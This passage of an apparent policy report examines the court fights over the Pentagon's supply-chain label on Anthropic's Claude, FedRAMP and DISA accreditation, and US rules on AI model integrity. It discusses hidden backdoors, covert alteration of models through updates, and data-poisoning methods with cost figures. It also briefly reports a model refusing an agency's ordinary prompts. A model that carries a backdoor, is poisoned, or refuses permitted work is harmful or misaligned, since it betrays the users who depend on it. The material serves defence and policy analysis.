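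A deployed model's weights stay the same, so updating it means replacing it entirely with a new model that Anthropic has to train. The cloud provider and the department each test the new model, and the department must approve it before anyone uses it for real work. Testers give it prompts that imitate the intended tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

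The executives who gave this account had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and could have contradicted them if Anthropic had a remote login. The government did not try to, and it relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own argument. The account is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic could not access Claude Gov after delivery.

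It is not evidence that nobody could, because the declarations don't cover privileged operators at the cloud company or the contractor.

### How the government's case changed

The Pentagon based its designation on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, its technology chief, wrote on 2 March. The memo made several technical claims, but the government defended only one of them when it asked Judge Lin to decide the case.

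| Concern in the memo | Anthropic's sworn answer | The government's later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | It has no access to deployed models | Offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this |
| Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic adds new data | Deployed models do not change | Did not pursue the point |
| A model could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The department and the cloud provider test each version before use | Argued that a future version could contain changes that are hard to detect |

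Judge Lin concluded that the designation rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could have cleared up if asked. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic to keep its future models sound. In one filing, the government said Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect its own moral and policy views.

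This argument is more serious than the one about remote shutdown because it concerns the stage when a developer does control the model.

### The argument from model updates

The government's filings and the D.C. Circuit's ruling each contain parts of the argument. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves.
2. AI models are opaque, so tests may not reveal everything a developer has put into them.
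3. The department needs new versions, because a model that never changes will become outdated.
4. The department must therefore trust the developer, and it had lost its trust in Anthropic.

Nobody disputes that Anthropic shapes each version of Claude, and its choices can affect a government user without any remote intervention. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. The agency temporarily lost a function it needed because of choices Anthropic had made for its ordinary customers. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness.

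Every other developer has the same kind of influence as Anthropic because it trains its own models. Judge Lin also pointed out that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

The claim about opacity did poorly in court, but it is stronger than the government's case suggested. Judge Lin noted that the department already tested each model on its intended tasks, and that the government had submitted no evidence that these tests would miss something Anthropic had planted. Published experiments on backdoors provide some of that evidence, since ordinary prompts seldom hit a rare trigger and the best detection methods need the model's weights. The judge described the department's tests as prompting the model, did not mention inspection of the weights, and gave no figures for how often the tests catch a planted fault.

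Opacity matters less for what officials seemed to fear most, that the model would reflect Anthropic's objections to certain military uses. Testers would probably notice a general reluctance to help with targeting, for instance, when they gave the model targeting tasks, just as the public health agency noticed the refusals. To hide it from them, Anthropic would have had to make the reluctance appear only in rare circumstances, and nobody produced evidence that it had done this or planned to.

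The two courts emphasised different aspects of the department's need for model updates. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny. Judge Lin had addressed a similar concern in her earlier ruling, writing that a possible flaw in a future version was not an emergency because the department decides when to install a new model.

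Both are right. The department can keep an old version while it tests a new one, and it can reject the new one. If it keeps rejecting new versions, however, its model will fall behind. Deciding when to update gives officials a chance to look for problems, but it doesn't help them know what to look for.

The last step is the weakest, because officials had little evidence that Anthropic in particular was likely to tamper with its models. Michael's memo cited the company's refusal of the contract term and its "increasingly hostile" comments in the press. It also cited two incidents:

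- An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The California record contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.
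- Michael said Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that this referred to a meeting in December 2025 at which, in his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. An arrangement like that could be unworkable in a war. It would still have been a rule about permission, since Anthropic had no technical means of withholding the model.

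Anthropic's open refusal is also weak evidence that it planned secret sabotage, because a company that meant to alter its model covertly would have had good reason to sign the contract and avoid attention. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the disputed restrictions for about two years, and during that time gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The government's conduct suggests it wasn't very worried about the model it already had. Its order gave military offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, agencies began discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Judge Lin treated the email and the Mythos talks as signs that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. The long removal period is a little easier to defend, since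 it would make sense if officials were concerned only about later versions.

Uncertainty about a supplier's cooperation is a better defence of the government's position than the risk of sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander can't easily plan to use a tool if its supplier may object to the next operation or decline to renew the contract. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by saying that the company was not trying to force the department to buy from it.

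Changing supplier would not remove the risk of a hidden alteration. The government told Judge Lin that it feared secret changes "regardless of" its contractual rights, and she took this as an admission that signing the contract would not have spared Anthropic the designation. By the same reasoning, the other companies' agreement to "lawful operational use" doesn't show that their models are free of hidden changes. The possibility that a developer could alter a model through an update is a better reason to test every developer's models more strictly than to exclude one developer.

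### The August ruling in California

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on all but one of its main claims, though she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no significant part. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that the designation violated Section 3252 and was arbitrary. Anthropic lost its claim that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every federal agency to stop using its products.

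The part of Judge Lin's ruling most relevant to model integrity concerns the definition of a supply chain risk. Section 3252 defines it as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read Congress as targeting covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open arguments about contract terms. She found no "articulable basis" for suspecting Anthropic of planning covert sabotage.

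### The September ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The 2018 law more broadly covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words limited "manipulate" to hostile acts. The majority instead used a dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and took the law's word "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes both definitions. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in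 the case.

With those meanings, a developer can manipulate a product by openly training it to behave in a certain way and deny a function by refusing to permit it. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

This also explains how the majority could set aside Anthropic's statement that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny reports that the judges answered that Anthropic influences each new version through training. The label that survives in Washington is therefore not a finding that Anthropic had tampered with Claude, or even that it was likely to do so secretly.

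Henderson thought the majority had read the law too broadly. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces limits the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it refused the secretary's demands.

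| | Section 3252 | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the act have to be hostile? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
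| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, two to one |

Both rulings can stand because the two definitions are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts disagreed more directly about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, while Judge Lin found that he had punished it for speaking out. The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of studying each contractor's use of Claude, but Judge Lin found no sign that he had properly considered milder measures.

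Henderson's reading seems closer to what most security specialists mean by a supply chain risk. The majority's definition covers both a supplier that hides malicious code and one that publishes a list of forbidden uses, although the two call for different defences. Testing and signatures may help against hidden code, but a buyer who objects to a contract term has to negotiate or buy from someone else.

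### What judges can establish about engineering

Courts are good at finding out who had access to what, because lying under oath can be punished and the opposing side has every reason to expose it. Concessions are especially useful evidence, since a party rarely gives up a helpful fact without cause. The government stopped arguing that Anthropic could reach deployed models, which was the most alarming claim in its own memo.

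Still, a fact can be "undisputed" in court either because both sides checked it or because one side had nothing to submit. Judge Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which courts use when the evidence leaves no important fact for a trial to settle. She did not inspect the software herself, and there was no trial at which experts could question the declarations. She used Ramasamy's declaration only as technical background when deciding whether the designation was lawful under Section 3252, and said her conclusion on that question did not depend on it.

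The D.C. Circuit's review was further removed from the engineering, because the judges asked whether the department had enough support for its decision, and courts give officials extra deference on national security. The majority's finding of "ample support" shows that the decision met the legal standard, not that the judges had assessed how likely Claude was to fail or contain a backdoor.

Neither case could show that Claude was free of hidden behaviour. Michael said in a declaration that the department was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, and Judge Lin noted that the government did not claim to have found any. That is mildly reassuring, but its weight as evidence depends on how thorough the audit was and which methods it used.

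The findings about access also apply only to the arrangement Anthropic described. Another developer might keep a monitoring service, a filter or staff inside the government's system. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo mentioned in Judge Lin's ruling. The ruling doesn't explain how that layer works or whether OpenAI can control it after delivery. To know whether the developers of Claude's replacements have equally little access after delivery, officials would need the same facts about each model: who can log in, who sees the monitoring data, who can change the filters and who approves a new version.

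### Further appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the advance notice Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had ruled that any error over notice was harmless because the department sent its supporting material on 19 March and considered Anthropic's response before rejecting it in June.

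A rehearing would probably focus on what Congress meant by "manipulate". In April, the panel had called the meaning of a supply chain risk under this law a "novel and difficult" question, in an order reproduced by Reason (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

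Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the case was still open in mid-November, though it mistakenly says Henderson thought Anthropic fit the definition. In California, the government had appealed Judge Lin's March order temporarily blocking the designation while she considered the case, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

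## What government cloud accreditation checks, and how well it has been applied

Disputes like the one over Claude are rare. Officials normally decide whether to trust a commercial system through accreditation, a government's formal acceptance that the system is secure enough for a given class of data. The American schemes cover the cloud around a model in detail, including how administrators log in and where data is encrypted, but have very few requirements for the model itself. FedRAMP, the scheme for unclassified federal use, has also approved a major Microsoft product after its own reviewers said they lacked confidence in assessing its security.

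### Who decides, and on what evidence

The Obama administration created FedRAMP to support its 2011 policy of moving agencies to the cloud. Before that, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and some interpreted the same requirements differently. FedRAMP was meant to let agencies share the vetting work.

Under Rev5, FedRAMP's older route, a cloud company writes a security plan and hires an accredited third-party assessor to test the service. An agency that wants the service reviews the results and decides whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's staff then review the whole package so that other agencies can reuse it.

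In the summer of 2026 FedRAMP opened a new certification route, 20x, to all cloud companies. According to the assessment firm Schellman, FedRAMP certifies these services itself, so a company no longer needs an agency to sponsor it. This removes a serious obstacle for newcomers, but FedRAMP may now certify a service before any agency has examined it. The route has four classes, and FedRAMP (2026) published their opening dates in July.

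| Class | Opening date | Uses for which FedRAMP considers the evidence adequate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 August 2026 | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses |
| B | 31 August 2026 | Most low-impact systems |
| C | 31 August 2026 | Most low- and moderate-impact systems |
| D | Pilot planned for late 2026, full opening for early 2027 | Most systems at any impact level, except those that process classified information |

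A FedRAMP class shows how much evidence a company has agreed to supply, and how often, but not how secure its service is. According to FedRAMP, many companies with excellent security want only Class A or B because the higher classes would raise their government prices. The agency still has to decide whether a service suits its data and purpose. It rates the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three ratings applies to its whole system. An AI assistant whose wrong answers could lead to deaths would therefore be a high-impact system even if it held no secrets.

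FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization" to make the agency's role clearer. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that too many people believed a "FedRAMP authorization" meant someone had accepted the risk for the entire government. The new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, but existing Rev5 approvals will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

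For the Pentagon's two-step approval, DISA starts from the FedRAMP package and adds the military's own requirements. It relies on a civilian agency's approval only if an accredited assessor tested the service. The defence procurement rule *239.7602-1 General* allows contracting officers, with some exceptions, to buy cloud services only from providers that have DISA's provisional authorisation at the right level.

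FedRAMP's baselines don't cover classified information. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets the requirements for classified and other national security systems, using the same catalogue of controls as FedRAMP. DISA's public guide stops at Secret, and outsiders can learn much less about how officials check the intelligence agencies' clouds above that level.

### The controls that matter most

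The catalogue is Special Publication 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's list of numbered security requirements, called controls. A baseline is a selection of controls for a given level of risk. According to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*, the Rev5 baselines contain 156 controls for low-impact systems, 323 for moderate and 410 for high.

Under 20x, FedRAMP instead sets out 46 indicators, which are short statements of what a company should achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists the related controls for nearly all of them. The table covers the five indicators most relevant to the risks from insiders, tenants and suppliers.

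| Concern | What FedRAMP expects of the company | Some related controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant separation | It uses network controls to limit traffic between systems | SC-04, SC-07 |
| Staff access | It ensures that each user or device "can only access the resources they need" | AC-06, PS-03 |
| Logging | It keeps central logs of events and changes that are hard to tamper with | AU-02, AU-09 |
| Software integrity | It uses "cryptographic methods to validate the integrity" of its machine-based resources | SI-07, CM-14 |
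| Supplier risk | It keeps identifying, reviewing and reducing risks from its suppliers | SR-03, SR-05 |

FedRAMP worded the indicators broadly so that companies could choose their own methods, but this leaves gaps. None of the indicators mentions hypervisors or processors that tenants share, so a company could control its network traffic perfectly and still be open to an attack like L1TF Reloaded, which reads another tenant's memory through the shared processor. DISA's separation rules are more useful against such attacks because they specify who may share hardware.

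FedRAMP has no separate indicator for background checks either, and lists the personnel controls under staff access. It does expect companies to grant access only when someone needs it and to disable privileged accounts after suspicious activity. Those rules could limit the damage from an angry employee, but an insider who behaves normally may not trigger the rule on suspicious activity. DISA goes further on vetting. For IL6, according to InfusionPoints, staff must have a background investigation, be US citizens, be eligible for classified access and need the information for their work.

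The supplier indicators are better suited to catching known flaws than sabotage. FedRAMP expects companies to monitor outside software automatically for vulnerabilities, but this works only after someone has reported the vulnerability. It would have missed the backdoor in SolarWinds' updates for most of 2020, because nobody had reported it yet.

The software integrity indicator comes closest to protecting a model. A company that treated the model's weights as one of its resources and checked their signature whenever a server loaded them would satisfy the indicator and probably catch a swapped file. FedRAMP also encourages companies to replace software with a new recorded version instead of editing it on a live machine, which would make secret changes harder.

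None of the 46 indicators mentions AI or model weights. An assessor could reasonably argue that the indicators still cover weights, but a company could also check its operating systems and applications and overlook the weights. Controls written for AI models are more specific, but the indicators do not include them.

### Taking an AI service through the process

Suppose a company wants to sell agencies an AI assistant that runs a commercial model on a hyperscaler's approved cloud. The process would go roughly like this:

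1. The company draws a diagram of the service and the data that flows in and out. In draft checklists for its older route, FedRAMP asks companies to show how customers and administrators get in, how updates reach the live system, and where data is and isn't encrypted. New weights arriving from the developer should appear among the updates.
2. The company lists the controls it inherits from the hyperscaler, such as security at the data centre, and the ones its customers must apply themselves.
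3. An assessor tests the controls that belong to the assistant. Scanners log in to its machines and look for known flaws in the operating systems, databases and code.
4. FedRAMP reviews the evidence and certifies the service. Each agency then decides whether to authorise its own use.
5. If the military wants the assistant, DISA carries out its own assessment.

Inheritance saves a lot of work, since hundreds of applications may run in the same data centre and nobody has to inspect its locks again for each one. But an application also inherits any weaknesses in the cloud it runs on, and DISA may withdraw the application's authorisation if the cloud loses its own.

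| Question | How FedRAMP's process deals with it |
|---|---|
| Are the buildings and servers secure? | Inherited from the hyperscaler |
| Does the hypervisor keep tenants apart? | Inherited from the hyperscaler |
| Who can administer the assistant? | Checked for the assistant |
| Is data encrypted as it travels? | Checked for the assistant, with some parts inherited |
| Does the software that runs the model have known flaws? | Checked for the assistant |
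| Are these the weights the developer released? | Not asked specifically, though the integrity indicator could cover it |
| Who could have altered the training data? | Not asked specifically |
| Has anyone searched the model for hidden behaviour? | Not asked |

The last three questions concern model integrity. A service could pass every check with a backdoored model if the developer put the backdoor in before delivery. Scanners wouldn't find the backdoor because they look for flaws in programs and settings.

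FedRAMP, which is housed in the General Services Administration (GSA), was not designed to judge whether a service does its job well. In a 2024 draft on emerging technology, FedRAMP stated that its process "does not certify the nature or quality" of a service's functions. It had planned to use benchmark results to decide which AI services to review early, but dropped the idea after feedback, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). Companies would instead supply model cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's intended uses and limits. A model card can help a buyer, but a developer won't list a backdoor it doesn't know about or wants to hide.

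FedRAMP (2025) introduced criteria for fast-tracking AI chat services in August 2025. Services had to offer features such as single sign-on, and either have demand from at least five large agencies or be recommended by the government's chief information officers. Companies also had to guarantee that nothing a model learned from customer data would leave the customer's environment without permission. That guarantee protects the government's secrets, but none of the criteria concerned the model's integrity. The first service listed for fast-tracking was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise.

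### Adding a model after approval

AI companies release new models every few months, so the rules for changing an approved service matter almost as much as the rules for approving it. FedRAMP has recently relaxed its rules for changes. Its *Significant Changes* describes the older process and lists adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an "adaptive" change. Under that process, the company had to submit a request and a testing plan, wait for the agency's approval, make the change and then have an assessor test it. If the results were bad, the agency could make the company reverse the change. For small changes, some agencies accepted a letter from the assessor instead.

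Under the 2026 rules, adding a model is still an adaptive change, but the company no longer needs permission. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires the company to notify customers within 10 business days of finishing the change. A new model could therefore answer an agency's questions for two weeks before the agency received formal notice. The notice must cover the reason for the change, its effect on customers, any new risks, the security analysis and the name of the person who approved the change. FedRAMP does not specifically require a hash of the new weights or the results of tests of the model's behaviour.

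Bigger changes still require advance notice. A company that plans to train a model on federal customers' data, or send the data to a new outside service, must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days ahead and its final plans at least 10 business days ahead. Routine maintenance requires no notice. FedRAMP doesn't specify which category covers a new version of a model that the service already offers. A company could plausibly call the new version adaptive, or even treat a minor revision as one of the "normal fixes and improvements" that count as routine.

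These categories make sense for protecting secrets, because a new model on the same servers doesn't usually expose data to anyone new. They are less suited to protecting integrity, because replacing the weights can change every answer even though the data stays in the same place.

FedRAMP argued in its draft of the new rules that approving a service should normally include permission to improve it. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) says the older approvals delayed the government's access to new capabilities, and that companies must still manage changes strictly. Slow approval can also harm security if it leaves an agency using software with a flaw already fixed for commercial customers.

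The Pentagon was more cautious with Claude Gov, testing and approving each new model before use. A civilian agency could ask for similar terms in its contract, but would have to know that FedRAMP no longer provides them.

### The approval of GCC High

The most detailed public account of accreditation in practice is ProPublica's March 2026 report on GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The report draws on internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. An assessor and the Justice Department had both judged GCC High acceptable by early 2020, and the department soon deployed it. FedRAMP began its own review in April 2020.

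FedRAMP had just become stricter. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP had approved many packages despite missing details. For GCC High, the reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where it was encrypted. Microsoft said this was too difficult to do for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email service, Exchange Online. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy, but the paper didn't show where data was encrypted and decrypted along the way. Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided that detail.

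According to a former reviewer, two outside assessors that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they too found it "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of staff time and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Microsoft lobbied for approval. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, supported the company and criticised FedRAMP's work. Rogers had approved GCC High for her department. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions.

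A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. The team found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The team wrote that refusing would affect the agencies already using the product, and that approval with conditions was better value. FedRAMP warned agencies about the deficiencies and unknown risks in a report attached to the authorisation.

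Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of the approval. It also said that FedRAMP never sent it the team's critical findings. John Bergin, who represented the company in the review, called the findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him. He also said the diagrams always had something missing because FedRAMP had no standard for drawing them. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't explain why other companies could satisfy the same reviewers.

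The case shows that a product can receive official approval even when the people who checked it have serious doubts. Agencies that read only the public listing would not have known about those doubts. The case doesn't show that GCC High was insecure. The reviewers mainly objected that they couldn't see enough to judge, and ProPublica did not report a breach of the product. The 2023 theft of officials' email involved GCC, Microsoft's cheaper Government Community Cloud.

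It also shows how hard it is to refuse a product that agencies already use. Justice's approval had encouraged other agencies and defence contractors to adopt GCC High while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. Reviewers could face the same problem with AI services. A company with a Class A certification has 12 months after winning its first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class, and a popular assistant could become hard to withdraw in that time.

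### Who checks the checkers

Cloud companies choose and pay the firms that assess them. GSA told ProPublica that this creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their obligations, and that auditors should report any problems formally. But FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share criticism privately if they were unwilling to put it in their reports, which suggests it was not confident that the official reports were complete.

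An honest assessor can also miss what a company leaves out. Kratos said in an earlier ProPublica investigation that its work determines whether "security controls are documented accurately", yet the Microsoft plan that DISA accepted did not mention engineers in China.

Companies can face prosecution for misleading the government. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee. It accuses her of making false statements about a cloud platform's security and hiding its deficiencies from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which was not charged, says it reported the matter itself. Prosecutions may deter lying, but they come years too late to protect an agency that has already moved its data to the platform.

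FedRAMP has also shrunk and narrowed its role. White House guidance in 2024 called for "an expert program" able to check cloud companies' security claims. By March 2026 FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Many agencies lack the staff to do that well. Under 20x, FedRAMP can certify a service without any agency having to examine it, so each agency could assume that someone else has looked closely.

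### The case for shared accreditation

Without FedRAMP, a small agency would have to negotiate with a hyperscaler alone, and would probably receive much less information. FedRAMP says companies in its higher classes give agencies evidence that they would never share with private customers. A common baseline also makes basics such as strong logins and central logs a condition of selling to the government. Justice officials saw even GCC High as an improvement on the department's old data centres.

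Reuse has a similar advantage. If 50 agencies rely on one careful review, the government can spend enough on it to make it better than any review the agencies would have done on their own, but a bad review would also affect all 50.

FedRAMP's reformers argue that their new rules address many of the old failings. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) promises clearer, more measurable evidence. Instead of writing long documents by hand, companies will supply structured data, drawn automatically from their systems where possible. That could prevent some arguments like the one over Microsoft's diagrams, and evidence from a live system is harder to polish than a written plan. This approach still depends on the company collecting the right data, and on someone with enough expertise to notice what is missing.

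Checks also continue after approval. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that companies must now report every quarter to keep their certification. In a preview of the new rules, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) required agencies to review each report and tell FedRAMP about any concerns. Regular reports should expose a company that stops fixing flaws, which a single inspection can't do. However, they will contain little about a model's integrity unless an agency asks for that information.

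In the summer of 2026, FedRAMP warned a list of providers that it would revoke their certifications on 5 August unless they presented a plan to correct their problems. That threat is credible for a service that agencies can easily replace, but FedRAMP's reviewers decided that refusing to approve one as widely used as GCC High would harm the government too much.

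## Rules written for AI models, and what they add on integrity

FedRAMP and DISA check the cloud around a model much more closely than the model itself. Since 2025, American officials and their advisers have written documents about models, covering where the training data came from, who can change the weights and how to look for hidden behaviour. The most detailed ones are voluntary. Congress passed binding provisions for the Pentagon in December 2025, but it mostly told the department to write rules without specifying what they should contain. None of the documents sets out a test for hidden behaviour that a model must pass.

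### Legal force and current status

The binding provisions are in the defence authorisation act for 2026 (the FY2026 NDAA), which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the defence secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to introduce a department-wide AI security policy. It also requires a review of current practice, with a report to Congress by 31 August. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a more detailed framework for companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon.

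Section 1513 does not bind those companies directly. The secretary has to write the framework and then put it into the department's contract rules. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the framework would also become part of CMMC, the scheme for certifying defence contractors' security. Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update in mid-June. The update and the August report go to congressional committees, and neither section requires the Pentagon to publish them, so outsiders may not learn whether the Pentagon was on time. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the 2027 act includes sections on reporting AI incidents and on deploying new models rapidly.

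President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They must also design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

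The other three documents are advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the first overlay in January 2026. In that outline, NIST (2026) covers only predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down or screens job applicants. The overlays for language models, AI developers and AI agents are due to follow.

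NIST planned to release a full draft of the first overlay between April and June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), still listed no full draft on 20 October 2026. NIST updated the page that day to rename the project, because a September executive order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The finished overlays will be optional, and NIST tells organisations they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

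American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies issued joint guidance on AI data security in May 2025 (NSA, 2025). It is for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. MITRE had published SAFE-AI a month earlier, with a notice that it does not represent official government policy.

### How SAFE-AI applies existing controls

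An assessor who has only inspected ordinary computer systems may not know what to ask about a model. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this using existing controls. It takes threats from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, and divides an AI system into its infrastructure, software, model and data. For each threat, it lists the controls in NIST's catalogue that apply to each part of the system, then describes the risk that would remain.

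An attacker might destroy or corrupt a model. Kressel and colleagues answer this threat with controls that limit who can reach the model, divide duties between people, restrict changes and log events. They warn that limiting access does not deal with an insider who already has it, and that tampering could still go unnoticed.

The mapping covers 100 controls and includes questions for assessors to ask the system's owners, with template answers for each organisation to fill in. An agency could add these questions to its next assessment without waiting for a new law, and its assessors would already know most of the controls. Even if a cloud company supplied the AI, the agency would have to ask some of the questions about its own system, because Kressel and colleagues expect the agency and the company to share responsibility for most AI controls.

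However, 15 of the 100 controls are not in any of NIST's standard baselines. They include provenance (recording where something came from), signed components, and tainting, which here means marking a model so its owner can recognise a stolen copy. An agency that applied only a baseline could therefore leave out some of the controls most relevant to model integrity.

### Where the training data came from

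The joint guidance is the most specific on integrity. NSA and its partners recommend keeping a signed record of where data came from and how it changed, in a database that allows additions but not unrecorded edits. They also recommend that whoever revises the data sign the new version. This is meant to prevent any single person or organisation from secretly altering the data, which would hinder insiders as well as outside attackers.

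They also explain that poisoning can be cheap because some popular datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address controls what future users of the list download from it. In many cases, about $1,000 would buy enough control for effective poisoning, and for one dataset $60 would be enough. Publishing a hash of each original file lets users reject any file that has changed.

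Hashes give less protection to datasets built from live websites. According to research the agencies cite, attackers who timed their edits to Wikipedia's regular snapshots could poison up to 6.5% of the site. The hash would then match the poisoned page. Since Souly and colleagues could plant a simple backdoor with 250 documents, an attacker might need to poison only a tiny fraction of that 6.5%. The agencies suggest making snapshots less predictable and having them independently checked before anyone trains on them.

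A government buying a finished commercial model usually can't inspect its training data. The agencies recommend that these buyers ask the developer to certify that the data contained no *known* compromised material. This would give the developer a reason to check the data, and the buyer grounds for complaint if the developer lied. But a developer that had failed to detect compromised material could still honestly sign the certificate.

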